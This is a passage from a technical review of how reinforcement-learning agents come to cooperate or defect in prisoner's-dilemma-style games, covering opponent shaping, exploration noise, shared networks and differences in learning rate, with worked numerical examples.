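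| Second term, through agent 2's update | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Total | +0.5 | −1.5 |

Agent 1 now moves towards tit-for-tat. Its degree of reciprocity is still 0, far below the threshold at which agent 2 would learn to cooperate, but raising it already makes agent 2's next update less harmful.

### Restoring the missing term

LOLA, the learning-aware method from the previous section, calculates the second term by differentiating through the partner's update. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) lists LOLA's drawbacks: it assumes that the agent knows its partner's learning rule, needs noisy higher-order derivatives, and counts only the immediate effect on the partner's update.

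Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, obtain the term from ordinary experience. Their agent plays a long sequence of episodes against a naive learner, remembers all of them, and maximises its own total reward over the sequence. The naive learner plays B games in parallel and updates its policy after each batch of episodes. Under their rule, COALA-PG, the gradient for each action has the weight

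(1/B) × (own reward in the rest of this episode) + (1/B) × (own reward in all later episodes, summed over the B games)

A naive learner's gradient ignores rewards that come after the current episode. The second part here credits an action with the rewards that follow once the partner has learned from it. It covers all B games because the partner learns from the whole batch and then uses its new policy in every game. One action changes that policy only slightly, but the change affects all B games.

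Meulemans and colleagues began with exact gradients, in a game with donation-game payoffs (b = 2, c = 1). Their learning-aware agent escaped mutual defection even when it started at always-defect. It learned to extort the naive learner, rewarding it just enough to keep it cooperating while taking the larger share. Two learning-aware agents that had learned extortion ended up cooperating when they trained against each other.

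Recurrent networks learning from sampled play showed the same pattern in sequences of 20 ten-round episodes, with B = 16. Against naive learners, COALA-PG agents earned considerably more than agents trained by earlier shaping methods. They got their partners to cooperate early in the sequence, then exploited them towards the end. In CleanUp-lite, a small two-player version of Cleanup, they again earned higher returns, and their naive partners did more of the cleaning. Those partners also earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods.

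In groups that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, COALA-PG agents learned to cooperate with one another. Meulemans and colleagues then trained the same network, with the same long memory, using two other weightings, and both led to defection. The first, from an earlier method called M-FOS, omits the 1/B factor on the current episode, where B is the batch size, and so gives that episode 16 times as much relative weight. The second followed each game separately and did not account for the partner's learning from the whole batch. Long memory was therefore not enough to produce cooperation, because the agents also had to give the right weight to their effect on the partner's learning.

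The correct weighting did not produce cooperation in every group. When Meulemans and colleagues removed the naive learners, the learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection, because none of them saw a partner learn during a sequence. LOLA's results also depend on the kind of partner each agent assumes. LOLA agents cooperated when they looked a few updates ahead, but when they looked many updates ahead, each in effect planned against a naive learner and tried to extort the other. The missing term thus gives an agent a reason to stop defecting unconditionally, but whether it then cooperates or exploits depends on its partners. Naive learners may not be essential, since Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation from ordinary independent learners by varying their co-players.

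### Later shaping methods

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes Advantage Alignment, which extends shaping to larger groups. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out for an agent than that agent's average. The method multiplies each other agent's advantage by a discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, then adds the result to the agent's own current advantage. Allowing for the others' learning in this way produces a form of reciprocity, in which the agent learns to favour actions that help the others if things have gone well for it so far, and actions that hurt them if things have gone badly.

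Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, could not reproduce Advantage Alignment's published results and left it out of their tournament. Their own method searches for an update rule that maximises an agent's return over a series of matches. The resulting rule does not use the partner's policy, parameters or rewards. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing this rule came to cooperate in 92.9% of rounds, while the agent using the rule cooperated in only 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed each series with the agent's final policy fixed from the first match, the naive learner cooperated in just 14.1% of rounds, so it was the continuing changes in the agent's policy that had produced the cooperation.

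Two copies of the rule cooperated with each other in 99.8% of the final rounds, but this is weaker evidence about selfish learners because self-play training credited both copies with the average of their two returns. A reconstruction of COALA-PG trained only against naive learners came last in the same prisoner's dilemma tournament, which would be expected if it had learned extortion and then met opponents that were harder to exploit.

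## How exploration noise wears down cooperation

Reinforcement learners have to act at random now and then, because an agent that always takes its highest-rated action never finds out whether the other action has become better. If two agents are cooperating and one defects at random, its partner cannot tell whether the defection was deliberate, and a partner that reciprocates will defect in response. By contrast, when one of two agents that always defect cooperates at random, it loses 1, its partner gains 3, and both defect again in the next round.

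With two actions, half of an agent's random choices match what it would have done anyway. An exploration rate of ε therefore produces accidents in ε/2 of rounds, or 5% of rounds when ε = 0.1.

### Recovering from an accident

If each player defects by accident in 5% of rounds, both avoid accidents in 90.25% of rounds (0.95 × 0.95). Two grim-trigger players therefore cooperate for only about ten rounds before one of them defects by accident. With a memory of one round, they can start cooperating again only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds.

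When two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by accident, they start taking turns defecting. The same happens when both are defecting and one cooperates by accident. The next accident is equally likely to lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection. In the long run, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four possible outcomes, however rare the accidents are.

After a slip, win-stay lose-shift players both defect for one round before they return to cooperation. Compared with uninterrupted cooperation, the player who slipped ends up 1 point worse off and its partner 5 points worse off. The table shows the long-run results in the donation game when both players use the same strategy and slip 5% of the time.

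| Strategy | Rounds of mutual cooperation | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 0.25% | 0.10 |
| Grim trigger | 2.5% | 0.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 25% | 1.00 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 82% | 1.73 |

Two players who start by cooperating would earn 2 per round with any of the last three strategies if there were no accidents. Accidents leave grim trigger hardly better than always-defect. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) therefore count win-stay lose-shift as the only robustly cooperative equilibrium for Q-learners with a one-round memory.

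### How exploration changes the incentives

Exploration also gives agents less reason to cooperate. An exploring partner follows its policy with probability 1 − ε and otherwise ignores what happened in the last round, so its degree of reciprocity drops from r to (1 − ε)r. In the running example, cooperating yields a higher return only if the partner's reciprocity is above 1/3. Exploration at ε = 0.05 lowers a partner's reciprocity from 0.35 to 0.3325, which is just below that threshold.

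Geng and colleagues work out what this does to the cooperative equilibria of the repeated donation game. Win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium only if

γ > c / [(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c)]

In the running example, the required discount factor is 0.5 when exploration is very rare, 0.65 at ε = 0.1 and 0.89 at ε = 0.2. Once ε exceeds about 0.23, no discount factor is high enough.

At ε = 0.1, grim trigger is an equilibrium only for γ between 0.39 and 0.97. An agent with a higher γ whose partner plays grim trigger does better by continuing to cooperate after cooperation breaks down. This lowers its payoff by 1 each round, but the partner will cooperate by accident about once in 20 rounds, which restores cooperation for a while.

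An equilibrium can exist and still be fragile. Q-values fluctuate as agents learn, and an agent changes its strategy when a fluctuation reverses the order of its two Q-values in some situation. Meylahn and Schäfer argue that this is most likely where the gap between the two values is smallest, so they compare the smallest gap in each equilibrium. For always-defect, the gap is c in every situation, whatever the exploration rate. For win-stay lose-shift, the smallest gap is γ(1 − ε)(b(1 − ε) − c) − c. The table gives both gaps for the running example with γ = 0.9.

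| Exploration rate ε | Smallest gap, win-stay lose-shift | Smallest gap, always-defect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 1 |

Meylahn and Schäfer predict that agents will cooperate most of the time when the first gap is larger than the second. In a donation game, this requires the discount factor γ to be more than twice the minimum at which win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium. The running example doesn't meet this condition at any exploration rate, so defection should dominate. With b = 5, cooperation should dominate if γ is above 0.63 at ε = 0.1, or above 0.83 at ε = 0.2.

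Meylahn and Schäfer tested the rule on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. Because the agents never stopped exploring, they measured the share of time the agents spent in each strategy rather than where learning ended. Grim trigger was practically absent throughout. The rule scored between 0.85 and 0.95 on macro F1, a measure of classification accuracy, compared with at most 0.5 for always guessing the same outcome.

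### A lattice of 900 agents

Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied exploration in a much larger system. They placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid with opposite edges joined. At every step, each agent chose one action, played it against all four neighbours and received the average payoff. It could see only its own last action and those of its neighbours. All the agents shared one deep Q-network, trained on their pooled experience with γ = 0.99.

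Each player received 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector received 1 + d and the cooperator −d, where d is the harshness of the payoffs. This is a donation game with cost d and benefit 1 + d. Weng and Lee varied d from 0.10 to 0.40, so the benefit-to-cost ratio ranged from 11 down to 3.5. The running example, with a ratio of 3, would be slightly harsher than anything they tested.

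Instead of ε-greedy, the agents explored by a softmax rule, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where the temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a temperature of 0.1, an agent takes an action rated 0.3 lower than the alternative about 5% of the time, and one rated 0.1 lower about 27% of the time. Accidental choices of the lower-rated action therefore become more common as the gap between the estimates shrinks, which does not happen under ε-greedy.

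Weng and Lee lowered the temperature linearly over 95,000 training steps and measured exploration strength by the average temperature over the first half of those steps. They then turned learning off and recorded the share of cooperative actions over 5,000 steps at a temperature of 0.10. They averaged each result over 30 random seeds.

Cooperation fell smoothly as exploration increased or payoffs became harsher. Weng and Lee measured the harshest payoffs at which agents still cooperated more than 55% of the time, and this limit fell steadily as exploration rose. At d = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high up to an exploration strength of about 0.2 and then declined. The decline also appeared in populations of 1,600 and 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, discount factors, replay buffers and optimisers. Larger networks cooperated more when exploration was weak, but not when it was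 strong.

Every population was tested at the same temperature, so the differences must come from what the network learned during training. Weng and Lee also report a decline when agents always took their highest-rated action in the test. However, they give the temperature for that test as 1, which under their formula makes choices more random than 0.10 does.

Stronger exploration also narrowed the average gap between the network's values for cooperating and defecting almost to zero. The values stayed bounded, so training had not broken down numerically. The narrowing resembles what happens to win-stay lose-shift in the table above, but it cannot explain the whole decline in cooperation, because the agents would still cooperate half the time if the gap were zero everywhere. Weng and Lee averaged the absolute size of the gap, so their measure does not show which action the network preferred.

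Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which has to fit conflicting experience from 900 agents. To test this, they divided the agents at random into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. Separate networks made cooperation less sensitive to exploration. The limit on harshness still fell at first, but it partly recovered under strong exploration. However, the grouped agents cooperated so much less overall that Weng and Lee had to lower the criterion from 55% to 15%, which weakens the comparison.

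Weng and Lee saw a clearer benefit when they gave the network the current temperature or a rough indicator of training progress, or both. These inputs are similar to the "fingerprints" that helped the StarCraft agents in the previous section.

| Added to what each agent sees | Cooperation compared with the original network |
|---|---|
| Temperature | Slightly higher under weak to moderate exploration, lower under strong exploration |
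| Training progress | Much higher in a narrow middle range, then falls sharply |
| Both | Steady, rising slightly as exploration increases |

With both signals, the network can learn separate values for the noisy early stage and the quieter late stage. This suggests that mixing the two stages causes part of the damage. It is less clear why the agents needed both signals, since the temperature falls as training proceeds and either signal can largely be inferred from the other.

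Exploration changes an agent's incentives even when the payoffs stay the same, because it makes each neighbour's response depend less on what the agent did. Weng and Lee therefore cannot rule out incentives as the full explanation just because cooperation collapses under unchanged payoffs. Their experiments do not separate this effect of exploration from the difficulty of training one network on everyone's experience.

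### Cooperation that depends on too little exploration

Less exploration does not always mean more genuine cooperation. Geng and colleagues show that two Q-learners can keep cooperating in the one-round donation game if they explore too little, even though defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating. Their analysis follows the average update for two agents with identical estimates, as if they shared one Q-table.

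Suppose both agents rate cooperation slightly higher than defection. They mostly cooperate, so their estimate for cooperating stays accurate. They defect only when exploring, so their estimate for defecting rises slowly towards its true, higher value. When it overtakes the estimate for cooperating, both agents switch to defection at once. Each now mostly meets a defector, and the estimate for defecting drops quickly because the agents update it in almost every round. The estimate for cooperating barely moves, so cooperation soon looks better again.

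The agents hover at the point where the two estimates are equal. Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium and show that it exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

This threshold is about 0.42 in the running example. At ε = 0.1, cooperation is the higher-rated action about 97% of the time. If agents ignore future rewards, their estimates for both actions settle at about 1.85, although defecting against such a partner would earn about 2.77. At ε = 0.4, cooperation is the higher-rated action only two thirds of the time. Above the threshold, only mutual defection remains. Agents reach the pseudo-equilibrium only if their initial estimates are optimistic enough.

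A high cooperation rate under weak exploration can mean that agents have not tried defection often enough to learn what it earns. More exploration then lowers cooperation by correcting their mistake. In the repeated game, exploration can also break up cooperation that is in each agent's interest. The cooperation rate alone does not distinguish these cases, but a researcher can do so by holding the partner's policy fixed and measuring what defection would earn.

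### Noise that helps agents stop defecting

Noise in learning comes from sampling as well as from random actions. An agent estimates its rewards from a limited number of rounds, so its updates vary by chance even when every agent's policy stays the same. Barfuss and Meylahn isolated this sampling noise in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, using agents that had a one-round memory and learned with Expected SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning.

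The first runs used noise-free updates, calculated from the exact average reward. From 250 random sets of initial values, at most 40–50% of runs ended at win-stay lose-shift, and only when both the learning rate and ε were below about 0.1. Agents then learned from batches of 2,048 or 4,096 sampled rounds, with ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. Over 1,000 of these runs, the share at win-stay lose-shift climbed to more than 80%. The shares at always-defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, so runs were leaving those strategies and tending to stay at win-stay lose-shift once they got there.

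Geng and colleagues calculate that the typical size of this noise is proportional to 1/√K, where K is the batch size, so quadrupling the batch size halves the noise. In their repeated donation game with b = 5, c = 1 and batches of 64, agents that started at always-defect moved to win-stay lose-shift.

They varied the batch size directly only in a one-round stag hunt (R = 4, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. Smaller batches led agents out of defection sooner. For learning rate α and rare exploration, the rates of switching are roughly

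- from defection to cooperation: exp(−K / 16α)
- from cooperation to defection: exp(−4K / α)

Smaller batches make both switches more frequent, but the second exponent is 64 times as large, so agents spend far more time cooperating. The result depends on these payoffs. Sampling noise pushes agents out of whichever equilibrium is easier to leave. In the running example, that is the cooperative equilibrium by Meylahn and Schäfer's measure.

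Random actions change what happens in the game. They can set off retaliation, and they make an agent's behaviour depend less on its partner's. Sampling noise disturbs only the agents' estimates, not the game or its equilibria, and lets agents stuck at defection escape it.

The exploration rate affects both, because agents need random actions to gain experience of the alternatives. This helps explain why Barfuss and Meylahn found that a middle range worked best. Their agents cooperated little at ε = 0.3 and learned more slowly at ε = 0.03. One of their games is equivalent to a donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. In that game, win-stay lose-shift is still an equilibrium for patient agents at ε = 0.3, but its smallest gap is narrower than that of always-defect at every γ.

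Random actions can also undermine defection if cooperation has effects beyond the partner's next move. In a second game from Geng and colleagues, the benefit of cooperation is b_A in a healthy environment and b_B in a degraded one, and the environment is healthy only after both players cooperate. If a defecting partner sometimes cooperates by accident, an agent that cooperates can sometimes make the environment healthy. Always defecting is an equilibrium only while γε²(b_A − b_B) < 4c. With c = 1, γ = 0.9 and a difference of 20 between the benefits, always defecting stops being an equilibrium when ε exceeds about 0.47.

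*Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar effect in agents that receive a bonus for keeping their policies random. In a prisoner's dilemma with environmental feedback, a moderate bonus keeps agents from settling firmly on defection. The environment then stays in better condition, which makes cooperation more valuable to agents that care enough about the future. At some intermediate levels of exploration, learning leads to cooperation from every starting point.

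## What sharing one network among the agents changes

Agents that learn from separate rewards can still share one network. Under parameter sharing, the same weights turn each agent's observation into that agent's action, and every agent's experience updates them. Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020) write in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that each agent then learns "independently", but they also call parameter sharing the most extreme case of centralised learning. Both descriptions are fair, because each agent has its own reward but they all train the same network.

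The agents that a paper calls "independent learners" may share a network, with only their rewards and observations kept separate. Guo and colleagues call their algorithm independent PPO, but their main training curves come from agents that share a network. In Cleanup, one network controlled all seven agents.

Researchers share one network among agents mostly for practical reasons. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos and colleagues (2021) explain that sharing reduces the number of weights to train, which shortens training and makes it practical to train large groups. Agents with the same task also don't each have to learn it from scratch. Christianos and colleagues add that papers often mention sharing only as an implementation detail.

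Sharing one network prevents agents with the same observation from taking on different roles, because they get the same action probabilities. In one of Christianos and colleagues' tests, each agent had to reach the landmark of its own colour without being able to see that colour. Separate networks can each learn one destination, but a single network receives nothing that distinguishes the agents. The usual remedy is to add a label identifying the agent to each observation. Terry and colleagues prove that one policy with such labels can reproduce any set of separate policies. That policy may still be hard to learn. In the landmark test, labelled agents did much worse with only three colours, and a larger network did not solve the problem.

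### One shared probability, two slopes

Suppose two agents play one round of the donation game and both cooperate with the same probability p, which the program stores only once. Each agent's expected payoff is 3p − p = 2p, which rises with slope +2 and is highest at full cooperation. An ordinary policy gradient with individual rewards nevertheless lowers p.

The policy-gradient update multiplies an agent's reward by the slope of the log-probability of its own action. It treats the partner's action as part of the environment, even though that action was sampled using the same p. At p = 0.5, the slope is +2 for cooperating and −2 for defecting, and the four outcomes are equally likely.

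| Agent 1, agent 2 | Agent 1's reward | Reward × slope for agent 1's action | Reward × slope for agent 2's action |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, C | 2 | +4 | +4 |
| C, D | −1 | −2 | +2 |
| D, C | 3 | −6 | +6 |
| D, D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | 1 | −1 | +3 |

The two averages add up to +2, the slope of the payoff when both players move together. The individual-reward learner's update uses only the −1, which is what a player loses by cooperating, and leaves out the +3, which is what it gains from its partner's cooperation.

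Pooling the agents' experience does not bring it back. Agent 2's reward, multiplied by the slope for agent 2's own action, also averages −1, so the shared p gets twice as much data pushing it towards defection. If the update averages over the two agents, p drops from 0.5 to about 0.494 in the first step, as it did for the separate learner in the earlier calculation. With exact gradients, two separate agents that start at the same p follow the same path as two agents that share one p.

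The learner obtains the missing term if each reward counts towards both agents' actions. Common reward does this explicitly by crediting each action with the total of both rewards, which gives a slope of −1 + 3 = +2. Self-play, in which a learner trains against a copy of itself, can do it less obviously. Lee and colleagues' self-play training credited both copies with the average of their two returns, which would give a slope of +1 in the donation game. A programmer can also include the term by accident, by writing the payoff as 3p − p and letting software differentiate it. The slope is then +2, unless the code holds the partner's copy of p fixed.

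Value-based learners face a similar limit. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study environments where rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action, as they do when the agent's partner runs the same policy. They consider learners that eventually almost always take their highest-rated action and whose estimates become accurate once their policy settles. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, every action it takes must be optimal given that policy. In a symmetric game against a copy, the two copies are then in Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium of a single-round donation game is mutual defection.

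Bell and colleagues' main example is Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in a closed box if it expects the player to take only that box. The player can also take a second box, which always holds a smaller sum. In their version, a player who takes one box with probability p earns an average of 10p from taking one box and 10p + 5 from taking both. Taking both always earns 5 more, but the policy's overall average payoff is 5 + 5p, which rises with p. These are the payoffs of a donation game against a copy with b = 10 and c = 5, plus a constant 5. A learner covered by the theorem can settle only on taking both boxes.

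The theorem does not apply to learners that never settle, such as the two Q-learners in the previous section's pseudo-equilibrium. Because their estimates are identical, both switch actions at the same moment, so each action's estimated value comes mostly from rounds in which both agents chose that action. Sharing a network can therefore sustain cooperation even in a one-round game.

### How one Q-table can leave always-defect

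In the repeated game, the same kind of coordination can lead learners to an equilibrium. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* analyses two players who remember one round and share a Q-table. Each player looks up the previous round from its own perspective, and the algorithm updates only the entry for the first player's action. The players start with an always-defect policy, in the state that follows mutual defection.

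The first theorem assumes no exploration, so both players look up the same situation in the same table and always choose the same action. In the running example, the learner therefore receives either 2 or 0, never −1 or 3. It in effect chooses between mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

Write Q(DD, C) for the estimated value of cooperating after mutual defection, and likewise for the other entries. The theorem requires γ to be above (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 in the running example, so that win-stay lose-shift is an equilibrium. The initial estimates must also satisfy

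P/(1 − γ) < Q(DD, C) < R/(1 − γ) − (R − P)/(1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C) < R/(1 − γ)

and Q(DD, D) must be below Q(CC, C). With γ = 0.9, the first condition becomes

0 < Q(DD, C) < 9.47 < Q(CC, C) < 20

The outer limits are the values of permanent mutual defection and permanent mutual cooperation. The middle figure is the value of defecting after mutual cooperation if the agents then alternate between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. The table follows one set of starting values that meets the conditions, with a learning rate of 0.1.

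| Estimate | Start | After 47 rounds | After 53 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q(DD, D) | 8 | 4.99 | 4.99 |
| Q(DD, C) | 5 | 5 | 7.39 |
| Q(CC, D) | 14 | 14 | 11.85 |
| Q(CC, C) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| **Strategy** | Always-defect | Lose-shift | Win-stay lose-shift |

At first, both players defect in every round. The reward is 0 each time, so Q(DD, D) shrinks by 1% per round until it drops below Q(DD, C). The players now cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, a strategy called lose-shift. They therefore alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and Q(CC, D) falls because it started far above the value of alternating. After three cycles it is lower than Q(CC, C). From then on both players cooperate in every round, and Q(CC, C) rises towards 20.

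Each stage depends on the starting Q-values. If Q(DD, C) started below 0, the estimate for defecting would never fall far enough to make the players switch. If Q(CC, C) started at 8 in this example, the players would alternate forever and each average 1.

The learner's final strategy defects after a one-sided defection only because it began by defecting everywhere and never reached that situation, not because it learned to retaliate. Even so, the result is an equilibrium, and a player who deviated would do worse.

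The conditions on initial values are sufficient but not necessary. As a practical starting point, the paper suggests learning the initial estimates from uniformly random play. In the running example, this gives 15 for defecting and 14 for cooperating in every situation. Those values fall outside the theorem's range, but without exploration the learner still passes through the same three strategies and reaches win-stay lose-shift after 21 rounds.

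Sharing matters here because it keeps the agents synchronised. Two separate tables with identical starting values would produce the same path, since both agents would receive the same rewards and make the same updates. With different starting values, one agent would usually switch to cooperating first. It would then earn −1, instead of the 2 it earned with the shared table, while its partner would earn 3 for defecting.

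### Adding exploration and a neural network

A second theorem covers learners that explore. If the learning rate α and the exploration rate ε are small enough, the learner reaches a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/α. However, the theorem's definition of a cooperative strategy includes lose-shift, and two lose-shift players cooperate only half the time.

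The simulations used γ = 0.6 and payoffs equivalent to a donation game with b/c = 9, which favor cooperation much more than those in the running example. Each combination of ε and learning rate had 100 runs of 2,000 rounds. Small values of both made cooperation likely, but no run produced cooperation at ε = 0.2. In this paper, ε is the probability of taking the lower-rated action, so 0.2 corresponds to an exploration rate of 0.4 as defined earlier.

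The paper's explanation for the failure is that win-stay lose-shift is no longer an equilibrium at that rate, but it still is one by Geng and colleagues' formula from the previous section. The smallest gap between its Q-values is only about 0.12, compared with 0.2 for always-defect, so Meylahn and Schäfer's comparison of gaps would predict mostly defection, which fits the result better.

The deep-learning experiment also relies on self-play. One small network trained first against a random opponent and then against itself, while ε fell from 0.5 to 0.01. Over five runs, the players reached win-stay lose-shift after about 6,000 iterations. This result extends the finding from a table to a neural network, but the experiment does not test whether two separate networks would learn the same strategy.

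The paper names self-play as its main limitation, because the proofs depend on it. It cites Barfuss and Meylahn for evidence about separate learners, which mostly played win-stay lose-shift in their study. Agents can therefore cooperate without sharing a network, although these agents needed suitable learning settings and sampling noise to cooperate so often.

### Comparing shared and separate networks

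Guo and colleagues trained independent PPO agents with and without a shared network and report "essentially identical convergence behavior". They show training curves but no table of final returns, so their evidence cannot rule out modest differences. The published Cleanup settings also list only one random seed. A billion steps took nearly the same time with and without sharing, although Guo and colleagues give faster training as their reason for sharing.

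The result fits the calculation for the donation game. If agents learn only from their own rewards, sharing a network does not add the effect of their actions on the other agents to the learning signal. Changing the reward does add it, and this usually raised returns considerably in Guo and colleagues' games. Piche and colleagues' language models also learned to defect, even though each model controlled both players. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners, which had separate parameters, defected as well.

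Sharing may matter more in other settings. Weng and Lee found much more cooperation with one network than with ten, though each of the ten learned from only a tenth of the agents.

### What a paper needs to report

A paper that credits cooperation to independent learning should first report whether the agents share network weights, Q-tables or stored experience, and whether their observations contain agent labels. It should also specify whose reward counts towards each action in the update, and whether the gradient passes through the partner's copy of the policy. If the gradient does pass through it, the agents are partly optimising their joint return, even if the paper describes the rewards as individual.

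Studies should also report the agents' starting values and random streams, because sharing either can keep separate learners synchronised. If two agents explore from the same random stream, they may try cooperation in the same rounds and never learn how much reward they lose by cooperating alone.

The most useful check is to repeat the experiment with separate networks and different initial weights. Each network should receive as much experience as the shared one did, since otherwise a drop in cooperation could be due to less training. If cooperation then disappears, the original result depended on sharing the network or on starting from the same weights.

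If cooperation survives, the researcher can hold one agent's policy fixed, as in the previous section, to check whether cooperating is in the other agent's interest.

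## Differences in learning rate and who ends up exploited

Agents that share a network also share its learning rate, but separate agents can learn at different speeds. If one learns much more slowly than the other, the faster agent faces an almost fixed partner and adapts to it. The slower agent is in effect committed to its current behaviour, which can help or harm it, depending on the game and its initial behaviour.

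### A slow learner in Chicken

In Chicken (R = 3, T = 4, S = 1, P = 0), let x₁ and x₂ be the two agents' probabilities of cooperating. Agent 1's expected payoff is x₁ + 4x₂ − 2x₁x₂, and its slope in x₁ is 1 − 2x₂. An agent therefore gains by yielding (cooperating more) when its partner defects more than half the time, and by defecting more when its partner defects less than half the time.

Suppose agent 1 starts by cooperating 45% of the time and agent 2 starts at 30%. At first, both gain by cooperating more. If they learn equally fast, agent 1 passes 50% first because its payoff rises more steeply with cooperation (a slope of 0.4 against 0.1). Agent 2 then gains by defecting, and ends up with a payoff of 4 while agent 1 gets 1.

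If agent 1 learns a hundred times more slowly, it has barely moved by the time agent 2 passes 50% cooperation. Agent 1's slope then points towards defection, so it drifts to full defection while agent 2 goes on to full cooperation, and the payoffs are reversed.

For learners that follow exact gradients in small steps, with learning rates η₁ and η₂, agent 1 ends up as the defector if

x₂ − ½ > √(η₂/η₁) · (x₁ − ½)

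When agent 2 is a hundred times faster, the square root of the speed ratio is 10, so the result depends almost entirely on whether the slow agent starts below 50%. If it starts at 55%, the fast agent learns to defect and the slow one gets 1. Over uniformly random starting points, the slow agent wins exactly half the time, as it would at equal speeds, so being slow is no advantage in itself.

Whether the faster learner exploits the other agent or is exploited depends on the direction in which both first move. If both start by yielding 40% of the time, both gain by yielding more, and the faster learner yields first. If both start by yielding 60% of the time, both gain by defecting more, and the faster learner defects first, leaving the other to yield.

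### Why slowness cannot rescue cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

A slow-learning defector wins in Chicken because cooperating is the best response to defection. In the one-round donation game, an agent's slope is −1 whatever its partner does, so both agents end up defecting regardless of their learning rates, which affect only how much each earns along the way.

Suppose both agents start with a 50% chance of cooperating and update once after each round. An agent with a learning rate of 0.1 stops cooperating after 5 rounds, and one with a learning rate of 0.01 stops after 50. The table shows the total expected payoffs up to the point where both always defect.

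| Learning rates | Agent 1's total | Agent 2's total |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0.1 | 3 | 3 |
| Agent 1 at 0.1, agent 2 at 0.01 | 36.75 | −8.25 |
| Both 0.01 | 25.5 | 25.5 |

Here the fast learner exploits the slow one, but only for a while. Choosing a learning rate is itself a donation game, because choosing the slow rate lowers an agent's own payoff by 11.25 and raises its partner's by 33.75, whichever rate the partner uses.

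Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues (2026), in *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms*, analyse the choice of learning rate for two firms whose pricing algorithms follow gradients. A high price counts as cooperation, and each firm wants to maximise its discounted profit over the whole learning path. When greed is at least as strong as fear (T − R ≥ P − S), as in the donation game, a firm always earns more by learning faster. No pair of learning rates is an equilibrium in this case, because each firm would prefer a higher rate.

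When fear is stronger, learning faster has a drawback, because a firm that cuts its price sooner makes cutting more attractive to its rival, which then follows sooner. In one example (R = 8, T = 9, P = −1, S = −3), where both firms start by charging the high price 90% of the time, a firm's best learning rate against a rival with a rate of 1 is about 0.91. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that, for some payoffs, both firms choose moderate rates in equilibrium. High prices then last longer, but both firms still end at the low price.

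More exploration can have the same effect as a higher learning rate. According to *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023), an algorithm that explores more learns sooner that defection is profitable, and it exploits its slower partner until the partner learns this too. Each side therefore has a reason to raise its exploration rate, which makes cooperation harder to sustain.

In repeated play, a slow learner can be committed to reciprocity. Suppose it starts the donation game with a 0.9 probability of cooperating after cooperation (p) and 0.1 after defection (q). Its degree of reciprocity, p − q, is 0.8, which is above the threshold of 1/3, so the fast learner learns to cooperate unconditionally. The slow learner then has no incentive to cooperate, so its p starts to fall.

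When p has fallen to about 0.43, the slow learner earns 2.57 per round and its partner 0.30. The slow learner's reciprocity has dropped to 1/3, and if it falls any further, the fast learner will start to cooperate less. A player with foresight would stop just short of this point, but an independent learner continues past it.

The relative speed of two learners changes the path they take, but not the stable outcomes they can reach. *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same region of stable outcomes even when one player learns 30 times as fast as the other. Relative speed can still affect which outcome they reach. In *From friend to foe and back*, a model of two species that adapt to each other, changing the relative speed leaves the stable outcomes in place but moves the boundary between their basins of attraction, as it does in Chicken.

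### Leaders and followers

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to an action and a follower then responds. Two-timescale analysis connects such games to learning by making the slow agent's learning rate vanishingly small relative to the fast agent's. It first finds where the fast agent settles when the slow agent is held fixed, then follows the slow agent's path, assuming the fast agent has settled at every point along it.

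*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) uses this method with the slow agent as leader, but its leader also accounts for how the follower's response changes with the leader's action. An independent learner does not, so it does not play like a Stackelberg leader even when it is slow. In Chicken, a slow learner that starts by cooperating 60% of the time soon faces a partner that always defects, and following its own slope then leads it to full cooperation and a payoff of 1. A Stackelberg leader would always defect and get 4.

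A slow agent can learn to lead if it judges its actions by what they earn after the other side has adapted. In *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) give the example of spammers who change their emails once a week while the spam filter retrains every few hours. The clicks the spammers get each week therefore already reflect the filter's response. Zrnic and colleagues prove that under suitable conditions the side that updates less often ends up at the leader's equilibrium.

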